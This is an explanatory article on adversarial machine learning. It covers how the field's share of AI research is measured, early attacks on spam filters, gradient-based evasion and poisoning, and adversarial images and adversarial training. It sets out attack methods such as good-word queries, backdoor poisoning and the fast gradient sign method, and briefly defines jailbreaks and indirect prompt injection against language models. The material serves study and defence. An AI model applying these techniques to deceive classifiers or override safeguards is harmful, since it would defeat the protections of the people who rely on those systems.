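# Adversarial machine learning as a research field and its share of academic AI research

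## What adversarial machine learning is and how the size of a field is counted

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems, defences against those attacks, and how to test both. It deals with failures that someone causes deliberately. For example, a spammer may choose words that get a message past a filter, or someone may wear glasses with a specially printed frame so that a face recognition system names the wrong person. Researchers were publishing attacks on spam filters by 2004. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, put the literature at more than 11,354 references on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024.

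*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the report of an expert workshop, puts adversarial machine learning at less than 1 percent of academic AI research "by some counts". The meaning of that figure depends on how the field is defined and how the research is counted.

### How a classifier learns, and what its score measures

A program that puts inputs into categories, such as one that sorts photographs by what they show, is called a classifier. At its centre is a model, which *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, describes as a set of anywhere from a handful to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs labelled photographs through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model's answers match the labels more often. The algorithm can't tell a sensible pattern from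 a silly one, so if grass in the background helps to pick out cows, the model's answers will come to depend on it.

The developers then score the model on photographs they kept out of training, called the test set. If it labels 950 of 1,000 correctly, its accuracy is 95 percent. That is a decent forecast of its accuracy on new photographs, provided they come from the same sort of source as the test set.

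An attacker breaks that proviso. Accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, but an attacker wants only one input that fails, and can search for it. Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for a photograph and *y* for its correct label. Accuracy is the probability that *f(x) = y* when *x* comes from the ordinary source. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. In the strictest case, it is the probability that *f(x + δ) = y* for every change *δ* the attacker may make. Making no change is one of the options, so robust accuracy can never be higher than accuracy, but it can be far lower. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, so it has an astronomically large number of slightly different versions, and an ordinary test set contains practically none of them.

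Lohn tried this on a picture of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University. A common image classifier labelled it a castle with 85.8 percent confidence, a reasonable label because the classifier had no category for universities. Lohn's program then made a series of small changes to the pixels. The picture looked the same to a human, but the classifier now labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. Each version of the attack took at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

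### The main kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the field's standard taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, in March 2025. It divides attacks on systems that classify or predict into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. Such an input, like the doctored picture of Healy Hall, is usually called an adversarial example.

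A poisoning attack comes earlier. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues cite an incident at VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and keeps updating its malware classification as new ones arrive. Somebody submitted files that were similar, but not identical, to those of one ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family. In a stealthier version, called a backdoor, the attacker puts a small patch on some of the training images and gives those images a false label. The finished model works normally except on images with the patch.

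Model extraction means working out a model's design or parameters, or building a close imitation, by sending the model inputs and recording its outputs. Researchers built an imitation of the security company Proofpoint's email filter this way and used what they learned from it to get past the real filter. The entry for this vulnerability in the US government's National Vulnerability Database was the only one about a machine learning model that Musser and colleagues knew of as of September 2022.

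Other attacks reveal information about the training data. Suppose a company trains a model on patients' records and sells diagnoses to the public. Models tend to be more confident about examples that were in their training data. An attacker who already has John Doe's details can enter them, see unusually high confidence, and conclude that Doe was among the patients. This attack is called membership inference. Lohn, who gives this example, points out that deleting the records after training does not prevent the attack, because the model retains information from them.

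Vassilev and colleagues also classify model extraction as a privacy attack, alongside membership inference. That category is slightly odd for the theft of a trade secret, and Lohn calls the whole group "confidentiality attacks". The classification affects the count because a paper on stealing models belongs to the field under the NIST scheme even if the word "adversarial" never appears in it.

Systems that generate text or images are open to most of the same attacks and to some new ones. A language model receives its instructions and its data as a single sequence of text, so a user can write a prompt that overrides the developer's restrictions, which is called a jailbreak. An outsider can also hide instructions in a web page that the model will later read, which is called indirect prompt injection. Developers look for such weaknesses by red teaming, a deliberate search for harmful or unintended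 behaviour.

### Threat models

Whether an attack counts as a success depends on what the attacker was allowed to do. Researchers specify this in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker sees the model's internals, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the model's general design but not its parameters. Lohn's attack on the Healy Hall picture was white-box, since Lohn had an exact copy of the model. White-box attacks assume a lot of access, and researchers study them mainly to find out how a system performs against the worst possible opponent. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer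 than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. A black-box attacker can also build adversarial examples against a substitute model and try them on the real target, where they often work.

The limits on what the attacker may change matter just as much. Lohn notes that a defence can hold against attackers who keep the average change per pixel small but fail against attackers who limit the largest change to any one pixel. Both kinds of change may be invisible to a person. A claim that a model is robust is therefore incomplete unless it specifies these limits. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a topic page from the engineers' association IEEE, calls robustness claims impossible to interpret without a stated threat model.

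### Neighbouring fields

AI security research is broader than adversarial machine learning because it covers protecting AI systems from attackers by any route, including the software and hardware around the model. Copying a model's files from a badly protected server is an ordinary computer crime, which concerns AI security but is not adversarial machine learning. Reconstructing the same model by querying it is model extraction, which belongs to both fields. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction in their taxonomy, which covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity.

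AI safety research partly overlaps with adversarial machine learning. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, describe it as work to identify, prevent and mitigate unintended behaviour in AI systems. Such behaviour can occur without an attacker. A self-driving car that misreads a stop sign because of snow is a safety problem, and if it misreads the sign because somebody put stickers on it, the problem also belongs to adversarial machine learning. Toner and Acharya classify both cases as robustness problems. Their account of safety also includes interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a model, and most interpretability research has nothing to do with attacks.

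Counts of AI safety papers also cover only part of adversarial machine learning. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes such counts using a written definition that includes research on adversarial inputs. The definition excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, although that research supplies the main defences against membership inference. A count of AI safety papers therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of adversarial machine learning papers.

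Generative adversarial networks are a separate subject from adversarial machine learning, despite the shared word. Developers train two neural networks against each other, typically one that produces fake images and one that classifies images as real or fake, until the fakes are good. The "adversary" is part of the training method, not an attacker. A few papers study attacks on these networks and belong to both subjects. The rest inflate any count of the field made by searching for "adversarial".

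### Counting a field

A field's share of AI research is the number of papers in that field divided by the number of all AI papers. Calculating it requires choosing a corpus (a collection of papers), a time period, and rules for which papers count as AI and which count as part of the field.

A hypothetical corpus contains 1,000 papers from a single year. Ten are about adversarial examples, 4 about poisoning, 6 about model extraction or membership inference, and 5 about jailbreaks. Another 15 are about generative adversarial networks. Three hundred only apply ready-made models to crop yields or X-rays, and none of them concerns attacks. One researcher counts only the classic subjects, adversarial examples and poisoning, and finds 14 papers. Another follows the NIST taxonomy and finds 25. They may also disagree about whether the 300 applied papers are AI research.

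| Topic rule | Applied papers count as AI (1,000) | Applied papers left out (700) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples and poisoning (14 papers) | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| All attack types in the NIST taxonomy (25 papers) | 2.5% | 3.6% |

All four answers are defensible, and the highest is more than two and a half times the lowest. A cruder method is to search only for the word "adversarial". If the papers on poisoning, privacy and jailbreaks don't use the word, the search returns the 10 papers on adversarial examples and the 15 on generative networks. Those 25 papers give a share of 2.5 percent, the same as the NIST rule, even though the 15 on generative networks don't belong in the count.

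Real disagreements about what counts as AI are at least this large. Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) note in *AI on AI* that the field has no widely accepted taxonomy to settle them. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) tested four rules on the same 72.6 million papers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The rules were a keyword search, a set of subject categories, a classifier trained on arXiv's own labels, and a method based on research clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another heavily. The cluster method found 1.7 million AI papers, while the categories and the classifier found 2.7 million each. All four rules agreed on only about 595,000. If a topic had 20,000 papers and they all counted as AI under every rule, its share would be 1.2 percent of the 1.7 million papers but 0.7 percent of the 2.7 million.

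Schoeberl and colleagues also checked how many papers from the top AI conferences each of these rules classified as AI. The keyword search identified 50 percent and the arXiv-trained classifier 81 percent. One of the papers the classifier missed was about releasing data under a mathematical guarantee of privacy, so a rule that misses AI papers can also exclude work close to adversarial machine learning.

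Researchers use much the same tools to identify papers on the topic itself. Keywords are easy to use but go out of date. Clusters pick up papers that use unexpected vocabulary, but somebody has to decide what share of a cluster's papers must be relevant for the cluster to count. Toner and Acharya started from clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained their keywords, then screened them by hand. A study of trustworthy AI, described in ETO's *Who cares about trust?*, used 25 percent. A third option is to train a classifier on human judgement. For AI safety, CSET staff labelled a sample of articles according to the written definition, and ETO's developers used those labels to test simple rules, such as whether an article contained certain keywords. They kept the rules that were right at least 74 percent of the time, used them to roughly label a much larger set of articles,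 and trained the classifier on that set. ETO asks readers to treat the resulting numbers as estimates, which seems right. By the end of 2024, CSET had similar classifiers for AI safety and cybersecurity, but the list in Aiken, Dunham and colleagues' *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (2024) includes none for adversarial machine learning.

The choice of corpus can also change the field's measured share. CSET's corpus includes CNKI, a large Chinese-language database, and CSET warns that its counts of AI research may differ from counts that exclude CNKI. If CNKI papers deal with attacks less often than other papers do, including them lowers the field's share.

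A field's share depends on the period counted. If a topic has 10 of 1,000 papers in one year and 60 of 2,000 in the next, its share is 3 percent in the second year but 2.3 percent over both years. A field whose share is growing therefore looks smaller the further back the count goes. The numerator and denominator also have to cover the same years and the same corpus. Vassilev and colleagues report 11,354 references, which is only a numerator. Turning it into a share would require the number of AI papers on arXiv from 2021 to July 2024, using a stated definition of an AI paper.

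## Spam filters: the first attacks on learning systems, 2004 to 2013

In the early 2000s many people sorted their email with a Bayesian filter, a classifier that learns from past mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. These filters did very well in ordinary tests. Paul Graham, a programmer who had helped popularize the method, reported a filtering rate above 99.7 percent in *So Far, So Good* (2003). In *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, Yerazunis (2004) found that most such filters levelled off at that level.

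Spammers were already trying to get past spam filters. Graham thought they could do so only by adding words common in legitimate email or using fewer words common in spam. Most of the early research is about adding words.

### How innocent words outweigh guilty ones

The usual Bayesian filter relied on naive Bayes, a rule that treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write the filter's calculation as a sum:

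score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over all words in the message, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects the share of all mail that is spam. Each word that is more common in spam then raises the score, and each word that is more common in legitimate mail lowers it. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold.

For example, a message might score +6 against a threshold of 0. The spammer keeps the sales pitch and adds innocent words that contribute −0.8 each, which means (with natural logarithms) that each is about 2.2 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Seven of these words lower the score to +0.4, which is still too high, but an eighth lowers it to −0.4 and the filter delivers the message. The filter's estimated odds that the message is spam have dropped from about 400 to 1 to about 2 to 3, although the recipient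 sees the same advertisement with eight extra words at the bottom.

Lowd and Meek named this the good word attack. It is a form of evasion, and the hard part is finding the words.

### Ten thousand messages to one inbox

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the free Bayesian filter POPFile, tried two ways of finding words that would get spam past a filter and presented the results at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) briefly describes both. The first was to add random words to a small spam message, but only 0.04 percent of the altered messages got through.

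The second attack used feedback. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), quoting a BBC report, describes how Graham-Cumming sent himself the same message 10,000 times, each time with different random words. Each copy also contained a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it. A second Bayesian filter, the "evil" one, learned from these alerts which words had helped messages get through, and this produced a small set of words that could get spam past POPFile.

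The attacker needed to know only whether each message had arrived, not how the filter worked. This partly answered Graham's 2002 argument that spammers could never guess which words were especially innocent to a particular person, since they could find those words by experiment. The words were indeed personal. They included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and a contributor to *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list discussion from February 2004, guessed that Graham-Cumming had been to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical. It took ten thousand messages per victim, too many to be worthwhile for a spammer, and a user could stop it by turning off remote images.

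### Filtering as a game

Later that year Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, went to the other extreme and assumed a spammer who knows everything about the filter. They modelled filtering as a game in which the filter's owner gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones, especially from blocking legitimate mail. The spammer gains from each delivered spam but loses a little with each change made to it. The spammer therefore looks for the changes that bring the score below the threshold with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain from delivery. In the simplest version, the spammer could add up to 20 words before the loss exceeded the gain.

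They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the lowest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter designed to anticipate the attack. For each incoming message, it identifies the spams that the spammer would have disguised as exactly that message, and uses their combined probability when classifying the message. It missed 93 spams and blocked no legitimate mail. In a harder variant, where the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spams and the new one missed 164.

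The large drop from 481 to 93 depended heavily on the set-up. The new filter had an exact description of the spammer's costs and strategy, while the spammer still assumed that the old filter was in place. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance kept swinging between two values. Words the spammer added became so common in spam that the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate email. The spammer then dropped those words until the filter treated them as innocent again, and went back to using them.

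### What a spammer can find out

In *Adversarial Learning*, also from 2005, Lowd and Meek called the all-knowing attacker unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn by sending queries. Their good-word study measured this for two realistic filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but maximum entropy chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

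When attackers had no feedback from the filter, adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried it. Adding words that were common in news articles or newsgroup posts and rare in spam worked much better.

A spammer who could send test messages did even better. The spammer starts with one blocked message and one delivered message, and changes one word at a time until two messages differ by a single word but one is blocked and the other delivered. The spammer then adds each dictionary word in turn to the message that is only just blocked. If the filter now delivers it, the word is good. A longer version also ranks the good words by strength. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

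| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public word lists, no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words found by testing | 59 words (3,083 tests) | 20 words (4,262 tests) |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 words (61,982 tests) | 9 words (68,987 tests) |

When nobody was attacking, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes, so anyone choosing between the two on ordinary accuracy alone would have picked it. But it was much easier to beat once the spammer could test it, because it put very large weights on a few words. Whether 60,000 tests are worth sending depends on the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 tests reasonable for reaching 10 million inboxes, but 10,000 perhaps too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

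The only remedy they found was frequent retraining. Attacks with the tested words cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63 to almost 100 percent. After retraining on mail that included attacked spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had at the start. This is an early form of what the field now calls adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked inputs to learn to resist them. The result shows only that filters can recover from word lists the defender has already seen. The researchers assumed, adding "(and hope!)", that filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

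### Sorting the attacks

By 2006 there were enough scattered attacks to need a classification. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), a paper from a group at Berkeley, classified attacks by three properties.

| Property | One kind | The other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker alters the training data | Exploratory: the attacker leaves training alone and probes the finished system |
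| Security violation | Integrity: harmful inputs pass as harmless | Availability: so many errors that the system becomes unusable |
| Specificity | Targeted: one input or a few | Indiscriminate: any input of a broad class |

The good word attack is exploratory and violates integrity. Causative attacks are now usually called poisoning. The scheme was useful because it included categories for attacks that few people had tried, such as corrupting a filter's training so thoroughly that its owner switches it off.

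Barreno and colleagues mathematically analysed a causative attack on a detector that accepts as normal anything within a fixed distance (the radius) of the average of past data, and keeps updating that average with whatever it accepts. An attacker who wants it to accept a particular intrusion feeds it points at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the intrusion, and the average moves that way. If the detector starts with *N* ordinary points, moving the average by *D* radii takes at least *N*(e^*D* − 1) attack points. For 100 ordinary points, that is 172 attack points for one radius and 1,909 for three. The attacker in this model knows the detector completely and supplies all the new data, so a real attacker would need more points. However, the detector is deliberately simple, and the researchers describe their list of defences as speculative.

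*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), from the same group, describes the subject as "an emerging field of study" and adds privacy to the possible violations. It also reviews two poisoning attacks that members of the group had carried out.

One attack targeted SpamBayes, a free spam filter. The attacker sends messages containing an entire dictionary. Because the messages are obviously spam, the filter is trained on them as spam. It then treats every word in the dictionary as more suspicious and starts sending legitimate mail to the spam folder. The attacker needs to know little more than the victim's language. The purpose might be to make the victim turn the filter off, or to stop a competitor from receiving orders. Mason (2008) quotes the abstract of the original study in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list. According to the abstract, controlling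 1 percent of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless.

The second target was a system that learned the normal pattern of traffic on a US backbone network to detect floods of malicious traffic. The attacker added junk traffic while the system was learning, so that a later flood would look less unusual. Junk that increased traffic by an average of 10 percent raised the share of floods the detector missed from 3.67 to 28 percent, and the attacker needed to see traffic only at the point where the junk entered the network. A more patient attacker could start with very little junk and add more each week, so that after each retraining the detector accepted slightly more of it as normal.

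### Following the gradient

Most of these attacks relied on details specific to their target. Researchers at Cagliari and Tübingen developed a more general method based on gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which a chosen quantity changes with each feature of an input. An attacker can use it to change the input in small steps, each in the direction that increases the damage most.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked one of the most popular classifiers of the time, which separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. They took an image from one class, gave it the other class's label, and shifted its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors on a separate set of images, recomputing the classifier after each step. They tested the attack on pairs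 of handwritten digits, such as 7s and 1s, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent, a considerably larger increase than the wrong label alone caused.

One image in a hundred is a larger share than an attacker could hope for in a big dataset, and results varied a lot between runs. The attacker also knew the training data, which Biggio and colleagues call "generally, an unrealistic assumption". They defend it as a worst case and point out that a real attacker could collect similar data instead.

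Gradient-based evasion attacks followed in 2013 and overturned a recent finding. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had built a detector for malicious PDF files around a nonlinear support vector machine, in which the effect of one feature depends on the others. Their most aggressive attack got 0.025 percent of malicious files past it, and they suspected that the nonlinearity made the detector robust. In *Wild Patterns*, a history and survey of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) explain that they were mistaken because the attack was good enough for linear classifiers, but nobody had designed one for nonlinear classifiers.

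Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, designed an evasion attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). The detector gives each file *x* a score *g(x)* for how malicious it looks. Starting from a file *x₀*, the attacker looks for the file with the lowest score within a distance *d* of *x₀*, using the gradient of *g* to choose changes that lower the score. The detectors in the experiment counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a PDF. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because removal might break the file.

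Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious file almost always got it past a linear support vector machine. The gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so the attack keeps adding the keyword most typical of legitimate files until it reaches a cap, then moves on to the next. This is the good word attack applied to another file format. The nonlinear version took more additions to evade. Neural networks resisted the basic attack best because their score was flat in many places, which left the attack no gradient to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones, the attack worked on neural networks too.

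They ran these experiments first with an attacker who knew the classifier completely, then with one who knew only its type and the features it used. The second attacker gathered 100 sample files, recorded how the target classified each one, trained a substitute classifier on the results and attacked that. Without the added term, this attacker succeeded only slightly less often than the first. Šrndić and Laskov later used the method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

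### Why the work stayed small

Much of this research appeared at specialised meetings on spam and computer security: the MIT Spam Conference, the Conference on Email and Anti-Spam, and AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security. Exceptions included the paper by Dalvi and colleagues, published at a data-mining conference, and the 2012 poisoning paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Spam filters and intrusion detectors had obvious opponents, unlike most other uses of machine learning. A researcher who classified photographs could assume that future photographs would resemble current ones, and had little reason to follow research on attacks.

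People who ran spam filters were not very alarmed either. In 2006 Graham-Cumming tested a new attack that floods a filter with one-word spams to dilute its statistics. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spams delivered. After reviewing the published attacks, Graham-Cumming judged the poisoning of Bayesian filters to be real "but either impractical or defeatable", but still called for more research. Vendors' opinions were less informative, since companies that sold Bayesian filters said poisoning didn't work and their competitors said it did.

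Mason co-wrote a report on a similar dictionary attack in 2004 and remarked four years later on not having seen spammers use it. Biggio and Roli describe how, from 2005, spammers put their message inside an attached image, where a filter that read only text couldn't find it. When filters began to extract text from images, spammers covered the images with random noise. Neither trick required estimating a word's weight. The academic attacks exposed real weaknesses, but they were seldom a spammer's easiest way past a filter, and this probably did as much as the choice of venue to keep the subject small.

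### When the field began

Biggio and Roli date the first work on adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied attacks on spam filters, followed immediately by Lowd and Meek. Many deep learning papers instead date the field from 2014, when work by Szegedy and colleagues on imperceptibly altered images drew wide attention. Biggio and Roli call this the field's primary misconception, and they cite a 2007 workshop at a leading machine learning conference and a special journal issue as evidence that the field was well established before 2014. They also describe the gradient attacks of 2013 and 2014 as parallel discoveries, made by their own group while trying to evade malware detectors and by Szegedy's while trying to understand what neural networks had learned.

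The dispute matters somewhat in practice, because researchers who missed the older work had to relearn its lessons. For example, attackers defeated distillation, a defence meant to protect neural networks, by training a substitute model and attacking that, which is essentially the method of the 2013 PDF experiments. Biggio and Roli also argue that the later literature adopted a misleading idea of what an attacker wants. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would cause an error, which is a sensible way to study how sensitive a network is. But a spammer doesn't need to keep the change that small and would rather be sure of getting through, so a security test should measure how performance falls as the permitted change grows.

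Biggio and Roli are not neutral, since their own papers are central to the history they tell, but their dates are right. The history could arguably start earlier. Biggio and Roli mention earlier work on fooling fingerprint readers with fake fingers, and Barreno and colleagues trace the theory to a 1993 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li. Kearns and Li proved that a learner that must keep its error rate below ε can in general tolerate an attacker only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training data. For an error rate of 10 percent, the limit is about 9 percent of the data.

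There are too few early papers to change the field's share of recent AI research much, and a keyword count can easily miss papers that use terms like "good words", "Bayesian poisoning" or "causative attacks".

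## Adversarial images: the finding that made the field grow

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that image classifiers have the same weakness that Biggio and colleagues exploited in PDF detectors. They studied deep neural networks, which had recently become the best method for recognizing objects in photographs. A deep neural network is a model with many layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a nonlinear function to the result. Szegedy and colleagues could make these networks mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

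*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, credits this result with triggering wide interest among computer vision researchers.

### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues took an image *x*, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label *l*. They wanted the smallest change *r* that would make the network label *x + r* as *l*. Solving this exactly is too hard, so they minimized

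*c*|*r*| + loss(*x + r*, *l*)

The first term penalizes large changes to the image. The second is the loss, the quantity that training normally reduces. It is high when the network gives label *l* a low probability, so reducing it moves the image towards the wrong label. They adjusted the constant *c* to find the smallest change they could that still worked.

The search succeeded on every network and image tested. One of the networks was AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. It labelled a series of doctored photographs as ostriches, although the typical pixel had changed by less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

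They also tested a classifier on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. With random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, the classifier was still right 51 percent of the time. Changes about a sixteenth as large, chosen by the search, reduced its accuracy to zero.

More surprisingly, some of the examples also fooled networks they had not been made for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. Examples that always fooled the first network raised the second's error rate to 5.9 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for random noise of about the same size. They called the share that transferred "relatively large", which overstates that result. But when they enlarged the changes by roughly two thirds, the second network's error rate rose to 43 percent, compared with only 2.7 percent for random noise of matching size.

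It was hard to explain how a network could classify new images well and yet fail on slightly altered versions of almost every one of them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but scattered among ordinary images as the rational numbers are among the reals. Every image would have one nearby, but a random change to the image would almost never produce it.

### How tiny changes add up

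A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers, which just add up weighted inputs.

Suppose a classifier gives an image the score *w·x*, the sum of each pixel value times its weight. An attacker adds a change *η* but may not alter any value by more than *ε*. The new score is

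*w·(x + η)* = *w·x* + *w·η*

To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker moves each value by the full *ε*, up where its weight is positive and down where the weight is negative. The change to the input is therefore *η = ε* sign(*w*). If there are *n* values and the average size of a weight is *m*, the score rises by *εmn*.

The limit *ε* stays the same however many values there are, but the effect grows with their number. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. With an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, the score moves by

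150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

No pixel visibly changes. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in many simple classifiers, a shift of 5.9 reduces the classifier's confidence in the right answer from 95 percent to about 5 percent. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, they typically move the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less, which is why a classifier can tolerate heavy noise and still be easy to attack. The method is essentially the good word attack with 150,528 pixel values in place of words, each of which barely affects the score.

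A deep network isn't linear, but for small changes it may be close. Write *J(θ, x, y)* for its loss, where *θ* stands for the parameters and *y* for the correct label. For a small change *η*,

*J(θ, x + η, y)* ≈ *J(θ, x, y)* + *η·∇ₓJ*

Here *∇ₓJ* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. It takes the place of the weights in the linear case, so the most damaging change is

*η = ε* sign(*∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)*)

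In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the signs, and moves every value by *ε* in the direction that raises the loss. The earlier search needed many steps for each image.

At an *ε* of 0.25, the method made one neural network misclassify 89.4 percent of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. Changes that large are visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On CIFAR-10, a public set of small colour photographs in ten classes, an *ε* of 0.1 produced an error rate of about 87 percent.

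Because the attack took so little computation, Goodfellow and colleagues could also use it during training. They gave equal weight to ordinary and attacked digits, and kept making new attacked ones as the network changed. The network's error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. When they trained with random noise instead, the error rate was still 86 percent or more.

### Training against the worst attack

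Adversarial training protects only against attacks resembling those used in training. For larger values of *ε*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that networks trained on fast gradient sign examples simply adapted to that narrow set and had no resistance to a stronger attack. They proposed to define the goal first, without reference to any particular attack:

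min over *θ* of E₍*x,y*₎ [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L(θ, x + δ, y)* ]

*S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes of at most *ε* to each pixel value, and *L* is the loss. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the developer chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data (E stands for the average). If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no permitted change to that image can cause an error.

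For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent, which is in effect the fast gradient sign method in many small steps:

1. Start at a random point within *ε* of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move each value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value is now more than *ε* from the original, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
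5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

On CIFAR-10, the limit was 8 brightness levels and each step was 2, so a pixel value that started at 100 could move up and down during the attack but had to stay between 92 and 108.

Adversarial training adds this attack to the ordinary training loop. The algorithm attacks each image in a training batch using the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, which keep their correct labels. The next batch needs fresh attacks because the network has changed. With seven attack steps, each update takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

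Projected gradient descent finds a strong attack, but not necessarily the strongest. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and nearly always ended at about the same loss. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The experiment supports that conjecture, but it doesn't justify their use of the word "guaranteed" to describe robustness, because the search might have missed a stronger attack.

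The robust MNIST network classified 98.8 percent of ordinary digits correctly and 89.3 percent under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried. CIFAR-10 was much harder. The robust CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3 percent on ordinary photographs and 45.8 percent under a 20-step attack. They called this result "still far from satisfactory", and later models have improved on it. The same network scored higher under weaker attacks, with 56.1 percent under the fast gradient sign method and 64.2 percent when the attacker used projected gradient descent on a separately trained copy.

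Robustness also required large networks. Small ones trained against the strong attack sometimes put every image in the same class.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2 percent on unattacked photographs with ordinary training and 87.3 percent with adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the opposite effect on MNIST, where their best adversarially trained networks made slightly fewer errors on ordinary digits.

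Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that attacked images act as useful extra data when training images are scarce. As the number of training images grows, the benefit shrinks and eventually turns into harm. To show why, they constructed an artificial dataset with two classes, +1 and −1, in which robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict.

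Each example has one strong feature, which equals the correct label 95 percent of the time. It also has many weak features, which are almost pure noise but lean slightly towards the label. Say there are 10,000 weak features, each shifted by 0.03 towards the label, with noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging them reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the average has the right sign more than 99 percent of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features. But an attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can reverse each shift. The average then has the wrong sign more than 99 percent of the time, while the strong feature has barely changed.

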